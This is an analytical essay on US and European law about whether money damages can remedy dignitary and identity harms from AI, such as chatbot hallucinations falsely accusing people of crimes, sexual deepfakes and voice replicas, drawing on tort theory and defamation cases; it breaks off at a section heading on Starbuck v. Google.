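# Whether money damages can remedy dignitary and identity harms caused by AI systems

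## Harms to reputation, dignity and identity, and the remedies the law offers

Dignitary harm is an injury to a person's standing, privacy or control over how others present them, whether or not they lose money. A newspaper that falsely calls a teacher a thief causes this kind of harm, as does a neighbour who posts her medical records. Identity harm is dignitary harm caused by copying or misusing another person's name, face, voice or body. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made both much easier to cause. Chatbots produce false claims that real people committed crimes, image tools produce sexual pictures of people who never posed for them, and voice tools imitate singers performing songs they never sang.

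A court can order the person or company responsible to pay damages or to stop the harmful conduct. A website can remove the material, and a company can change its system or send a correction to the people who saw a falsehood. Money is the usual remedy in tort (the law of civil wrongs outside contract), but it is poorly suited to these injuries because much of what the victim lost never had a price. People have long disagreed about whether any sum can make up for that loss.

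### What separates dignitary harm from lost money and distress

In *Dignity and Deepfakes*, Goodyear describes a high school athletic director who made a fake recording of his school's principal shouting racist and antisemitic slurs. The principal's employer briefly suspended him. Any pay he lost is financial loss, and any fear or humiliation he felt is emotional distress. A further injury is that other people heard what sounded like his voice saying things he never said. He would have suffered that injury even if he had lost no pay and felt no distress. A woman whose colleagues pass around a fake nude of her suffers the same kind of injury before she finds out, and so before it can cause her any distress.

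Goodyear divides this kind of injury into loss of control over one's public image, damage to reputation, and shame. He draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who argued that people build a public "face" through their dealings with others, and that society can withdraw it. "Dignity" is harder to pin down. Goodyear cites a study that found the word used inconsistently across more than 900 US Supreme Court opinions, and the philosopher Ruth Macklin dismissed it as "a useless concept". The narrower idea of control over how one appears to others is easier to work with, and it explains why labelling a fake as fake does not solve the problem. Rothman (2026), in *Reframing Deepfakes*, points out that a person in a degrading fake suffers humiliation even when no viewer believes it is real, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

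American law has started to treat dignitary harm as an injury that courts can compensate in its own right. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes "Restatements", summaries of the common law on which courts often rely. *Dignitary Harm* (2025), a draft section of its Restatement on tort remedies, lists dignitary harm separately from emotional harm, harm to reputation or privacy, and financial losses such as lost earnings. The Institute's members approved the Restatement as a whole in May 2026 (American Law Institute, 2026). Under the draft, a jury may infer significant dignitary harm, and its value, from the facts of the wrong itself. But it should generally not make separate awards for inferred dignitary harm and distress, so the distinction affects what a victim has to prove more than the total award.

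Public Knowledge's *AI and Digital Replicas*, a short guide from a US advocacy group, classes harms to privacy, reputation and emotional well-being together as "dignitary harms", separate from commercial ones. This broad category suits AI cases fairly well because a single fake often damages both reputation and privacy. Distress is still worth treating separately because it needs its own evidence.

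### Three ways AI systems cause these harms

A hallucination is a false statement that an AI system generates and presents as fact. Chatbots produce them because the underlying model predicts likely next words, and a likely sentence about a person need not be true. When a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT about himself, it generated a story that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by the privacy group that took up his case, adds that the story correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. Those true details would let a stranger connect the story to him and believe it.

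A sexual deepfake is a realistic synthetic sexual image or video of a real person, made without that person's consent. Grok, xAI's AI system built into the social network X, let users digitally undress the person in an ordinary photograph. Users did this to classmates, colleagues and celebrities. Goodyear (2026), in *Kodak to Deepfakes*, puts the number of resulting deepfakes in the millions. Lawsuits against xAI followed.

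A digital replica is a realistic synthetic copy of a real person's voice or appearance. In 2023 an AI-generated song called "Heart on My Sleeve" imitated the voices of the recording artists Drake and The Weeknd. It became a hit, and Rothman recounts that people took it for a genuine release. A convincing imitation can cause financial loss and identity harm together, because it can replace a singer's paid work and attribute to the singer words they never sang. Replicas become a problem when the person copied did not agree to them. With consent, they can be legitimate, as when performers license them or people who have lost the ability to speak use them to talk.

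### Who might have to answer

Three parties may have contributed to the harm: the user who typed the prompt or posted the result, the platform that hosts or spreads it, and the developer that built the AI model or offers it to the public. One company can be both platform and developer.

The user who makes a deepfake is the obvious culprit, but suing them is often impractical. Many are anonymous, and others are children who could pay little in damages, such as the middle-school pupils Goodyear mentions who made fake nudes of their classmates. When an AI system hallucinates, the user has typically done nothing wrong and may be the victim, as Holmen was.

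Goodyear argues in *Dignity and Deepfakes* that the law should focus on how deepfakes spread, and therefore on platforms, rather than on how they are made. He reasons that most of the injury happens when other people see the fake, and that it is hard to build a filter that blocks harmful fakes without also blocking legitimate expression. Courts are also reluctant to ban a technology that has lawful uses. This argument is persuasive for a deepfake made with one company's tool and posted on another's site. It is much less persuasive for Grok, where one service both made the images and offered a place to post them, and it barely applies to a hallucination, which reaches its reader directly from the developer's product.

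Some legislatures have targeted the tools directly. Rothman describes a 2024 Tennessee statute that creates liability for knowingly distributing software whose primary purpose or function is to produce an identifiable person's likeness or voice without authorization. The statute probably doesn't cover general-purpose models. California passed a law in 2025 that bars civil defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

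### The legal wrongs

American law has no general claim for "injury to dignity." *The Puzzle of the Dignitary Torts* explains that tort law protects dignity through separate causes of action, so a victim has to fit the facts into one of several older claims, each with its own gaps.

Defamation covers a false statement of fact that reaches someone other than the victim and damages the victim's reputation. The claimant must also show some degree of fault. If nobody but Holmen saw the murder story, a defamation claim would fail.

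The privacy torts are four claims that the scholar William Prosser set out in 1960: intruding on someone's seclusion, publicly disclosing private facts, portraying someone in a false light, and appropriating a name or likeness. False light, the closest to defamation, covers highly offensive fabrications about a person.

The right of publicity gives people control over the use of their name, image, likeness and often voice. Rothman and Goodyear both equate it with Prosser's appropriation claim. It dates from an earlier panic over a new technology, the portable camera. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected Abigail Roberson's claim over a flour company's use of her portrait on 25,000 advertisements, and the outcry led the legislature to create a right the next year. A claimant generally has to show that the defendant used her identity, for its own advantage, without her consent, and that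 injury resulted. States differ on what counts as advantage. New York's statute covers only advertising and trade, while California's common law accepts an advantage of any kind. The difference is important when someone posts a sexual deepfake for free out of spite. In *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025), a federal court let a claim over AI voice clones go forward under the New York statute, one of the first rulings of its kind.

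A claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress requires outrageous conduct that causes severe distress. Such claims are hard to win, and the First Amendment, the US guarantee of free speech, makes them harder.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires companies to keep personal data accurate. Holmen's complaint to the Norwegian regulator relies on that duty, so it does not require proof that a reader believed the story.

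Product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the injuries it causes. Under its strict form, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. People disagree about how far product liability should extend to AI. The ALI Adviser's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* presents the mainstream argument that problems of proof justify making commercial AI distributors strictly liable, because a company that bears the full cost of injuries has reason to take reasonable care. The article objects that this leaves out how much more expensive it would become to compensate people through insurance.

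Newer statutes sit on top of all this. Rothman cites a count of 122 deepfake laws passed between January 2023 and May 2025.

### Two American rules that block many claims

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of content that someone else supplied. If a user posts a sexual deepfake on a social network, the victim can sue the user but usually cannot sue the network for defamation, false light or infliction of distress. The statute also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith.

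Section 230's protection for platforms has exceptions, including one for intellectual property. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether that exception covers the right of publicity. The Third Circuit let a right of publicity claim proceed in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), but the Ninth Circuit had blocked one in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007). Goodyear wants courts to follow the Third Circuit because platforms would then have to remove fakes when notified or risk liability.

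Because the shield depends on the content coming from "someone else", a developer's claim to it looks weak for the sentence calling Holmen a murderer, which no outside user wrote. An image that a system generates from a user's photograph at the user's request is a harder case.

A public figure who sues for defamation must prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Despite the name, spite is not required. Private individuals can usually succeed by proving less, often only carelessness. The actual malice test depends on the speaker's state of mind, which makes it hard to apply to a language model. A court would presumably have to ask what people at the company knew, and when. *Starbuck v. Google*, a defamation suit over false statements by Google's AI, raises that difficulty.

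### The remedies

Money comes in several forms, which differ mainly in what they measure.

| Remedy | Purpose | Does the victim have to prove a loss? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compensatory damages | To put the victim where they would have been without the wrong | Usually, though a jury may sometimes infer dignitary harm from the wrong itself |
| Presumed damages | To compensate where the law assumes that the wrong causes harm | No |
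| Statutory damages | To pay a sum, or a sum within a range, that legislation sets | Not the amount |
| Nominal damages | To record, with a token sum, that a wrong took place | No |
| Punitive damages | To punish and deter, beyond compensation | The amount depends largely on the defendant's conduct |
| Disgorgement | To take away what the wrongdoer gained | No, because the gain is the measure |

Statutory damages matter most to people who are not famous, because unlike a film star, they cannot point to a fee they would have charged for the use of their face. Rothman notes that California added statutory damages to its publicity law in 1971 for such people. The sums vary widely. Alabama's publicity statute provides $5,000, while California in 2025 raised the figure for maliciously circulating sexual deepfakes to $250,000. Disgorgement is less useful to ordinary people, because although it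 could take profits from a company that sells cloned voices, it takes nothing from a harasser who made no profit.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, with penalties for disobedience. In a takedown, a platform removes content after a complaint, usually without a court's involvement. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the victim reports it, though only the government can enforce that duty.

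Correction can mean changing a system so that it stops producing a falsehood, or telling the people who received the falsehood that it was false. A company can do either without the other. Changing the system can be difficult. When noyb complained in 2024 about a wrong date of birth, OpenAI replied that it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

### Four tests for any remedy

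These remedies can be compared by whether each one repairs the loss, vindicates the person, stops the harm from continuing, and deters future harm. A remedy vindicates the person if someone with authority publicly confirms that they suffered a wrong or that the statement was false. It deters future harm if it gives a developer, a platform or a user a reason to behave differently.

A remedy may repair a loss, vindicate the victim, stop the harm or penalize whoever caused it, but it often does not do all four. A confidential settlement can repair a loss without vindicating anyone. A takedown may stop the harm within two days but cost whoever caused it almost nothing. By the time noyb filed Holmen's complaint in March 2025, OpenAI had connected ChatGPT to web search, and the chatbot no longer called him a murderer. He still feared that the false data remained in the system. noyb asked the regulator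 to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model. It also suggested a fine, but that would go to the state, so Holmen would receive no money from any of these measures.

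## Can money make up for an injury to dignity?

The case for saying no has four steps:

1. To compensate someone is to leave her no worse off than she was before the wrong.
2. That takes a sum of money she would count as equal to the injury.
3. No sum is equal to lost standing, or to lost control over one's own image.
4. So money cannot compensate for these losses.

The fourth line follows from the first three. Anyone who still wants courts to award damages for a deepfake must either reject one of the first three or justify the award by something other than compensation in this strict sense.

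This difficulty doesn't arise with lost wages. If the school principal in the faked recording had lost $3,000 in pay during his suspension, a cheque for $3,000, with interest, would put his bank account where it would have been. The American Law Institute distinguished financial harm from pain and humiliation in its 1979 Restatement, in a passage that Radin (1993) examines closely in *Compensation and Commensurability*. The Institute wrote that damages for financial harm should put the injured person in a substantially equivalent position, but that there is "no scale" for measuring pain and humiliation. It still called awards for such suffering compensatory, though it said they could match the suffering only very roughly.

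### Naming a price in advance

One way to look for a sum that would make up for the injury is to ask how much money a person would accept beforehand to let a sexual deepfake of her circulate among everyone she knows. If there is a smallest amount she would accept, it should leave her indifferent between having both the money and the deepfake and having neither.

Many people would not agree to such an injury at any price, so there is no figure to find for them. Others might name a figure, but it would measure the wrong thing. Hershovitz (2017), in *Treating Wrongs as Wrongs*, explains why with a car accident. An employee of the retailer Sears reversed a van over Rosa Kresin, a healthy woman of 73, and left her blind and in a wheelchair. She almost certainly would not have agreed to that at any price. Hershovitz argues that the deeper problem is that asking what price she would have accepted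 treats the injury as a voluntary deal, and people experience a harm differently when they never agreed to it. He cites experiments by the psychologists Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner in which the same harm hurt more when people believed someone had intended it.

The same point applies to deepfakes. A performer who licenses an explicit digital replica of herself chooses the buyer and the terms, and her fee is the price of pictures made with her consent. That fee is a poor measure of the harm to a woman whose classmate makes similar pictures from her holiday photographs, because most of her complaint is that she never consented.

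Asking her afterwards what she would pay to make the images vanish works no better, because her answer depends largely on how much money she has. Nor can anyone infer a price from her precautions. If she turned down a monthly subscription to a service that searches the web for fakes of her, she made a decision about her own budget. Hershovitz holds that a risk someone runs for her own reasons differs from one that somebody else imposes on her.

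None of this proves that no sum of money could equal the injury. In the definition Reiff uses, two values are incommensurable when neither is greater than the other and they are not equal. Philosophers have long disputed whether many values are incommensurable. Radin illustrates the dispute with an example adapted from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a man can earn $100,000 more by taking a job in a distant city but will lose his wife's company. If he goes, does he value her company at less than $100,000? The philosopher James Griffin thinks people who choose between two things must be ranking them on some scale. Raz thinks the choice does not imply such a ranking. Radin has asked law students the question and found them split, and she has found no argument that changes their minds. Her own intuitions favor Raz's view.

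The claim that no sum of money equals lost standing rests on an intuition that many reasonable people do not share. Sceptics of damages do not need that claim, because even if every injury to dignity has an exact dollar equivalent, no court has a way of finding it.

### Payment as redress

Radin responds by giving up the idea that compensation must leave the victim as well off as before. She thinks the law contains two conceptions of compensation. In the one she calls commodified, the injurer in effect buys the victim's bodily integrity at a price the court sets later. In the other, payment is redress, which brings the wrongdoer to recognize the wrong and shows the victim that other people take her rights seriously. The wrongdoer must give up something important and the victim must receive it, but the two sides need not balance.

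To explain why money should be the important thing, Radin draws partly on the legal scholar Louis Jaffe, who suggested that a society that prizes money can show its sincerity by making people pay it. She adds that money is the only thing that matters to a business, and so the only significant thing a business that has done wrong can give up. That probably isn't true of every company, but it is a good reason not to dismiss payment by an AI developer as crude, because a corporation cannot feel remorse and gives up very little by stating regret.

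Radin agrees with the sceptic that if injuries and money are incommensurable, no payment restores the victim to her old position or to an equally good one. But she denies that restoring people is the only point of making wrongdoers pay. Courts have been less willing to say so outright. In *McDougald v. Garber* (1989), New York's highest court accepted as a "legal fiction" the idea that money can compensate for an injury, and added that an award may at least give some solace. Radin thinks solace is not enough to justify damages because it does nothing to right the wrong. A deepfake victim might enjoy a holiday she buys with her damages, but she would enjoy it just as much if she had won the money in a lottery.

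### The power to make someone answer

The legal theorists John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky care more about who can demand redress than about the money. *Rights and Responsibility in the Law of Torts* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2012) describes tort law as giving the victim of a wrong a legal power to hold the wrongdoer liable, an avenue of "civil recourse" that the state owes its citizens. According to a review of their book *Recognizing Wrongs* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the victim acquires a power to bring the defendant into court to answer for what he did. On their view, the violation does not by itself create a duty to compensate. Compensatory damages are only the most common form of redress the victim can seek in court, alongside injunctions and punitive damages.

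If this account is right, it hardly matters whether $50,000 equals the injury. The account also suits identity harm unusually well. A person whose face appears in a sexual deepfake had no say in how someone presented her to the world, but the power to sue gives her a say in whether that person has to answer for it. A complaint to a regulator gives her less say, because officials decide whether to pursue it and what to ask for.

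*Morality and Institutional Detail in the Law of Torts* criticizes civil recourse theory on two grounds. It argues that Goldberg and Zipursky defend the theory by appeal to equality, fairness and individual sovereignty, but leave out the moral rights and duties that would explain why the victim deserves an answer. They also fail to explain some ordinary features of lawsuits, such as why victims have to start the case themselves and why a legal duty to pay appears only at the end of it. Having to start the case is a practical problem for deepfake victims. The power to sue an anonymous harasser is of little use to a schoolgirl who can't afford a lawyer and doesn't know whom to name in the complaint.

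### Damages as a public statement

Hershovitz thinks the main purpose of a tort judgment may be to declare that the defendant wronged the plaintiff. His leading example is *Alcorn v. Mitchell*, an 1872 Illinois case. Alcorn, a rich man, had sued Mitchell for trespass and lost. Just after the court adjourned, Alcorn spat in Mitchell's face in front of everyone. Mitchell had no medical bills and lost no pay. A jury gave him $2,000, the trial judge cut that to $1,000, and the Illinois Supreme Court let the reduced award stand. Hershovitz calculates that, relative to average incomes, the $1,000 was worth a little over $250,000 in today's money.

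Hershovitz explains Mitchell's loss by what Alcorn communicated when he spat on him, roughly that Alcorn ranked above Mitchell. Drawing on the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, he argues that a wrong nobody answers stands as a claim that people may treat the victim this way. A crowd in the courtroom wanted Mitchell to reject that claim by killing Alcorn, but the jury rejected it by making Alcorn pay damages.

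Hershovitz thinks the jury had reason to award money rather than just say so in words, because people often judge sincerity by what others are prepared to do. If a parent never makes a sacrifice for her child, people have reason to doubt her when she says she loves the child. The size of an award therefore matters because it shows how seriously the court takes the wrong. Kresin's jury awarded $15 million for her pain, disability and disfigurement, in addition to her expenses. Hershovitz doubts that the figure was an accident and reads it as the jury's way of recording that she was hurt about as badly as anyone could be.

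A sexual deepfake that someone posts to humiliate a classmate closely resembles Alcorn's spit. A hallucination is harder to fit into this account because nobody at OpenAI meant anything by the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. But Hershovitz also addresses accidents. The Sears driver did not intend to hurt Kresin, yet by reversing without checking his mirror he acted as though he did not have to watch out for her. A surgeon whose scalpel slips despite all her care expresses no such disregard, but if everyone treats the slip as unimportant, they imply that the patient never had a right to competent treatment. A developer that offers the public a chatbot, knowing that it sometimes invents crimes and attributes them to real people, looks more like the driver than the surgeon.

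A statement also needs an audience, but most civil cases end in settlements that outsiders never read. In 2005 a security guard at a Burlington Coat Factory store wrongly accused Toya Brown of theft, spat on her and abused her with racial slurs. She settled for $29,000. Hershovitz regrets that she was not fully vindicated in public, but he thinks the payment still had some value because she and those responsible both knew that she had forced them to pay for what they did.

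### Paying for the violation itself

A related approach, mostly from English law, treats the invasion of a right as a loss in itself. The legal scholar Jason Varuhas, who has defended this approach at length, argues that damages for wrongs such as false imprisonment compensate for the interference with the protected interest, whether or not the claimant felt distress or lost money. This challenges the sceptic's first argument, because the court puts a value on the right that the defendant invaded rather than trying to restore the claimant's earlier well-being. The award also affirms that the right was hers.

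Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, similarly argues that people who distribute sexual deepfakes should be liable for breach of privacy, even when any sensible viewer can tell that the image is fake, and that this liability would vindicate the victim's interest in privacy. He compares a private subject to a gene and each depiction of it to one of the gene's variants. If a person's naked body is private, then so is every picture of it, including the inaccurate ones. He also prefers privacy to defamation for a practical reason. If true images fell under one claim and false images under another, a victim would have to argue in court about whether the picture resembled her, which is the discussion she wanted to prevent.

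A defender of this approach still has to choose a number. Like suffering, the right not to appear in a sexual deepfake against one's will has no market price. But under this approach, a claimant who bore the ordeal calmly, or who did not know about the images for a year, should still receive some damages.

### Sums that insult, rank or license

When a payment expresses how seriously a court takes a wrong, a small payment can itself do harm. In *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes*, a Wisconsin case, a company repeatedly asked a couple for permission to haul a mobile home across their land. They refused, and Mr Jacque said it was not a question of money. The company's workers crossed anyway. The sheriff issued a citation for $30, although he could have taken up to $1,000, and Hershovitz finds it hard to see that sum as anything but a comment on how little the wrong mattered. The Jacques sued. The jury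 found no actual loss and awarded $1 in nominal damages and $100,000 in punitive damages. The state's supreme court eventually upheld the punitive damages. To a deepfake victim, the $5,000 that Alabama's publicity statute provides could feel like the sheriff's citation if one of the world's richest companies paid it.

Larger awards are a problem when they depend on the victim's income. If courts valued a sexual deepfake by the fee its subject could have charged, a film star might collect millions and a teacher next to nothing for the same kind of image. Age raised a similar problem when Sears appealed against Kresin's award. Its lawyers argued that $15 million was too much for someone of her age. Her lawyers called the argument insulting, and the appeal court refused to cut the award. An older person will probably live with her injuries for fewer years, so Sears had a point arithmetically,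 but accepting its argument would have required the judges to say that she was worth less than a younger woman.

A fixed schedule of awards would take income out of the calculation, and some reformers have proposed one for pain and suffering. Radin worries that a schedule would write into law a scale whose existence is in dispute. She reproduces a nine-point table of severity that American insurance regulators published in 1980. Death is at the top, and "emotional only" is at the bottom, one step below cuts, bruises and rashes, so a woman whose colleagues had all seen a fake nude of her would rank below someone with a rash. Even researchers who found the table useful thought the bottom category was too broad.

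The remaining objection is that a known price turns a prohibition into a fee. Hershovitz sees punitive damages as one safeguard. Courts consider the defendant's wealth when setting them, so they help make rights into limits that people must respect and can't simply pay to ignore. Whether awards of any realistic size would change a developer's conduct is a separate question. The legal scholar Richard Abel would go much further. He argues that damages for pain and suffering "commodify our unique experience", and he would replace tort law with social insurance that helps people whatever the cause of their misfortune. Under his scheme a deepfake victim might get her therapy paid for, but nobody would have to answer to her, which seems a serious loss.

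Radin takes Abel's worry seriously but does not share his conclusion. In a society where people buy and sell most things, she says, they may come to see a payment "for" an injury as a purchase, whatever the judges intended. She does not know how to test this, but she guesses that courts still hold to the older understanding while the view of payment as a purchase is becoming more common among scholars.

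Some economists reach Abel's conclusion from the opposite direction. They argue that people do not buy insurance against their own pain and suffering, so they evidently do not think it is worth the price, and the law should not make them pay for it through higher prices. Radin suggests that people may instead refuse to buy it because they do not think any sum of money is equal to their pain. If so, they may still want a wrongdoer to pay.

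### What claimants say they want

All of these theories rest on assumptions about what victims want. In the 1980s, Bezanson, Cranberg and Soloski of the University of Iowa asked some victims directly. For the Iowa Libel Research Project, they interviewed 164 people who had sued the media for libel, as well as 67 news organizations. They also analysed nearly every American defamation case with a reported decision between 1974 and mid-1984, leaving out claims with no plausible basis. They set out the main results in *The Economics of Libel*.

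They asked the plaintiffs what the newspaper or broadcaster could have done immediately afterwards to satisfy them. Nearly three-quarters said that a retraction, correction or apology would have been enough, and fewer than 4 percent said that only money would have satisfied them. Even among those who reported financial harm, nearly all would have settled for one of these remedies. Nearly three-quarters of the plaintiffs had contacted the media before suing, and nearly all of those said they had asked for a retraction, correction or apology. The media provided one in roughly 20 percent of cases, but the plaintiffs who sued anyway thought it inadequate.

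By the time the plaintiffs sued, their aims had changed. Most wanted to restore their reputation or to punish, and about half listed punishing the media and deterring similar stories among their reasons. Roughly 20 percent said they were suing for money to cover actual economic harm. Many were angry at how the newsroom had treated them when they complained, and some used words like "seething".

The lawsuits rarely brought plaintiffs much money. Fewer than 10 percent of seriously litigated claims succeeded, and only 10 to 15 percent of cases ended in a paid settlement. With few exceptions the sums were small, averaging about $20,000 in court and $7,000 in settlements. Yet the plaintiffs who wanted to repair their reputations were the most satisfied with their litigation, although they lost more often than any other group. Those who sued over economic harm were the most frustrated. Bezanson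 and colleagues concluded that many plaintiffs "win by suing", because they publicly deny the story by filing a suit.

That strongly supports Goldberg and Zipursky's emphasis on the power to sue, and counts against the view that the money is what matters. But the plaintiffs were looking back, and someone who has sued a newspaper and lost has a motive to remember caring about the truth more than the money. In *Principle and Interest in Libel Law After New York Times*, Cass also questions whether plaintiffs cared so little about damages, given that media defendants settled only between a half and a sixth as often as tort defendants in general, and that jury awards were rising so fast.

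Cass partly answers the question about settlements. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, a newspaper can lose to a public official only on a finding of actual malice. Readers, sources and potential recruits may think less of a newspaper after such a finding, so it has reasons to fight regardless of what the plaintiff wants. Jurors set the awards, and their views of the press may be poor evidence of plaintiffs' motives. The "less than 4 percent" figure is probably the weakest part of the Iowa evidence, because it depends on people's recollection of a choice that most of them never had. The finding that plaintiffs asked for corrections first is stronger, because many editors confirmed that plaintiffs cared about some form of exoneration apart from money.

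Someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal is in much the same position as the Iowa plaintiffs, whose main complaint was that the story was false. Holmen's complaint, which sought no damages, was also about a falsehood. But Holmen is a private person, while about 45 percent of those interviewed in Iowa had held or sought public office and could expect a lawsuit to make the local news.

A correction does little for the victim of a sexual deepfake, since a fake can humiliate her even when nobody believes it. Publicity, which helped the Iowa plaintiffs clear their names, can also make her injury worse. Nearly 70 percent of those plaintiffs recalled their lawyer warning that a suit would lead the media to repeat the libel. A mayor might accept that, but a deepfake victim who sues risks prompting new viewers to look for the images. Hershovitz notes that, for this kind of reason, many people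 with claims over sensitive matters such as sexual assault settle privately or don't sue. Court orders for anonymity offer only limited protection. As Keren-Paz observes, the opposing side, the lawyers and sometimes the claimant's family still learn what the case is about, and they may be the people she most wants to keep it from.

The Iowa percentages are therefore not a reliable guide to what victims of image-based abuse want. Some victims may care much more about having the images removed and keeping the matter quiet than about public vindication. They may also have more use for money than a small-town politician did, if they need therapy or have to change schools or jobs. Interviews with libel plaintiffs forty years ago are too weak a basis for offering all these victims a public declaration instead of damages.

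### The dead

The sceptic's view that money cannot make up for an injury to dignity seems strongest in a case such as the release of a sexual deepfake of an actress who died ten years ago. She will never feel humiliated by it, and no award can console her.

The theory that treats dignity as a commodity can most easily explain how money could remedy an injury to someone who has died. If a person owned her image as she owned her house, her heirs would inherit it and could collect for the damage. Radin points out that the problem arises for those who deny that injuries are like damage to property, because solace, she writes, cannot be inherited. Her examples are people whom an accident has killed or left permanently unconscious. Traditionally, damages covered suffering only if the victim was conscious of it, and did not cover death itself. American survival statutes let relatives recover what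 the victim could have claimed for pain before she died, but a deepfake made after her death causes her no pain to claim for.

A court could in principle compensate the dead actress's children for their distress, but that is a separate injury, and this remedy would not cover an actress with no surviving family. Civil recourse does not help much either, because the person with the power to demand an answer is dead. Hershovitz's theory helps somewhat more, because a judgment that the fake wronged her could still correct people's beliefs about how she may be treated. But he developed the theory for victims who had a social standing to defend, and it is debatable whether the dead have one.

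Legal scholars have begun to propose rights for this situation, and Goodyear collects several of them. Mark Bartholomew argues for a "right to be left dead". Anita Allen and Jennifer Rothman support a limited right to privacy after death, as long as it does not unduly restrict the living. Yvette Joy Liebesman would let a right of publicity outlast its owner only for a limited time. The choice between privacy and property matters because an heir who inherits the actress's image as property can sue over the deepfake and keep the damages, but can also license a replica that the actress would have refused at any price.

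## Damages for false statements by chatbots and AI search

When a chatbot or an AI search summary falsely accuses a living person of a crime, the obvious claim under American law is defamation, and the usual remedy is damages. Judges developed the elements of defamation (falsity, publication to someone else, fault and often harm) for newspapers, letters and gossip. These elements fit AI systems awkwardly, mainly because only the developer can find out what its system generated for other users.

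### What a claimant has to prove

Falsity is usually the easiest part of a defamation claim to prove, but hallucinations often mix invention with fact. James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in a federal court in Illinois over its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that in May 2025 these summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. If they did, that was plainly false. He also objects to a September 2026 summary containing the phrase "former drug-dealing kingpin". Keene did go to prison in the 1990s for a drug offence, and American courts treat a statement as true if its gist is true, so Google can defend "kingpin" more easily than the murder claim.

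Publication is harder to prove. A newspaper prints the same sentence for every reader, and a plaintiff can prove it by buying a copy. A chatbot answers one user at a time, and the same question may produce a different answer an hour later. A woman who types in her own name and reads that she embezzled from her employer does not know whether her employer ever saw that statement. She needs either a witness who did or the developer's logs, which she can normally get only through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side has to hand over evidence. To reach discovery, she has to survive a motion to dismiss, which requires her to allege that somebody else read the statement. Publication is somewhat easier to prove for search summaries, because many people search for the same name. Keene names several people who he says saw the same results or similar ones.

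A private claimant generally has to show at least carelessness, but it is unclear what a careful developer would have done differently, since every large language model sometimes hallucinates. Public figures have to prove actual malice, which against a company means identifying the people responsible for the publication and proving what they knew. No employee wrote the statement, and probably nobody at the company knows it exists until someone complains. Claimants therefore rely heavily on complaints they sent before the system repeated the false statement. Keene says that he complained twice in May 2025 and again after 27 June, that Google privately apologized for an unknown error by its AI platform, and that false statements kept appearing for more than a year afterwards.

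Harm was difficult to prove long before AI, because people who come to think badly of someone rarely tell her so. A manager who reads in a search summary that an applicant has a conviction for fraud will probably interview somebody else.

### When American courts presume harm

The common law dealt with this by presuming harm. A jury could award a substantial sum for libel, which covers written falsehoods, without evidence of any loss. It could do so for spoken falsehoods only in a few especially damaging categories, known as defamation per se, which typically include accusations of serious crime, sexual misconduct and professional unfitness. Many states now use those categories for written statements too, and most of the AI cases fall into at least one of them.

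The US Supreme Court limited presumed damages in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), after a magazine falsely called a Chicago lawyer a Communist. It held that a private person who proves only carelessness can recover only for "actual injury". This injury includes humiliation, mental suffering and damage to reputation as well as lost money, but the plaintiff must produce evidence of it. To recover presumed or punitive damages, the plaintiff must prove actual malice.

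Eleven years later, in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders*, the Court decided that this limit does not apply when the speech does not involve a matter of public concern. Dun & Bradstreet, a credit reporting company, had told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor was bankrupt. A 17-year-old it paid to check court filings had mistaken the bankruptcy of the contractor's former employee for the contractor's own. The Court upheld an award of $50,000 in presumed or compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without requiring actual malice.

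In states that allow presumed damages at all, the position is roughly as follows.

| Who is suing, and over what | Fault needed to recover anything | Fault needed for presumed damages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A public figure | Actual malice | Actual malice |
| A private person, over a matter of public concern | At least carelessness | Actual malice |
| A private person, over a private matter | Usually carelessness | The same |

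A chatbot's answer is hard to place in that table. Whether someone committed murder is normally a matter of public concern, which points to *Gertz*. But the leading opinion in *Dun & Bradstreet* gave weight to the fact that the credit report went to only five subscribers, whose contracts forbade them to pass it on. An answer that one user reads in private looks more like that report than like the magazine in *Gertz*, although the user is free to repeat it. If a court accepted the comparison, a private claimant could collect presumed damages after proving only carelessness. That would be a large change, and no American court seems to have ruled on it.

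Even if a court presumes that readers thought less of the claimant, she still has to show publication, meaning that someone else read the statement.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*: a reader who did not believe it

In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covers gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. It generated a summary in which the plaintiff accused Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, of embezzling from a gun rights organization. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon realized the summary was wrong and published nothing. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial.

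Walters lost on nearly every element of his claim. The marketing trade site PPC Land reports that Cason held that a statement is not defamatory if the reader does not believe it to be factual. Walters argued that OpenAI was at fault because it had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate, but he had no evidence that anyone there could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. He also admitted that the episode had not harmed him. He could therefore seek only presumed damages, which required proof of actual malice, and he could not prove it.

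The result is hard to object to. A scholar such as Varuhas, who treats the invasion of a right as a loss in itself, might say that Walters deserved something, but the right sum for one man's brief misunderstanding would be close to nothing. The reasoning is more open to dispute. If a claim fails whenever the reader has doubts, a developer escapes liability because its product has a poor reputation. The ruling came from a Georgia trial judge, so it doesn't bind other courts, and a Delaware judge declined to follow it a year later.

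### *Starbuck v. Google*: 22 statements and a number from the chatbot

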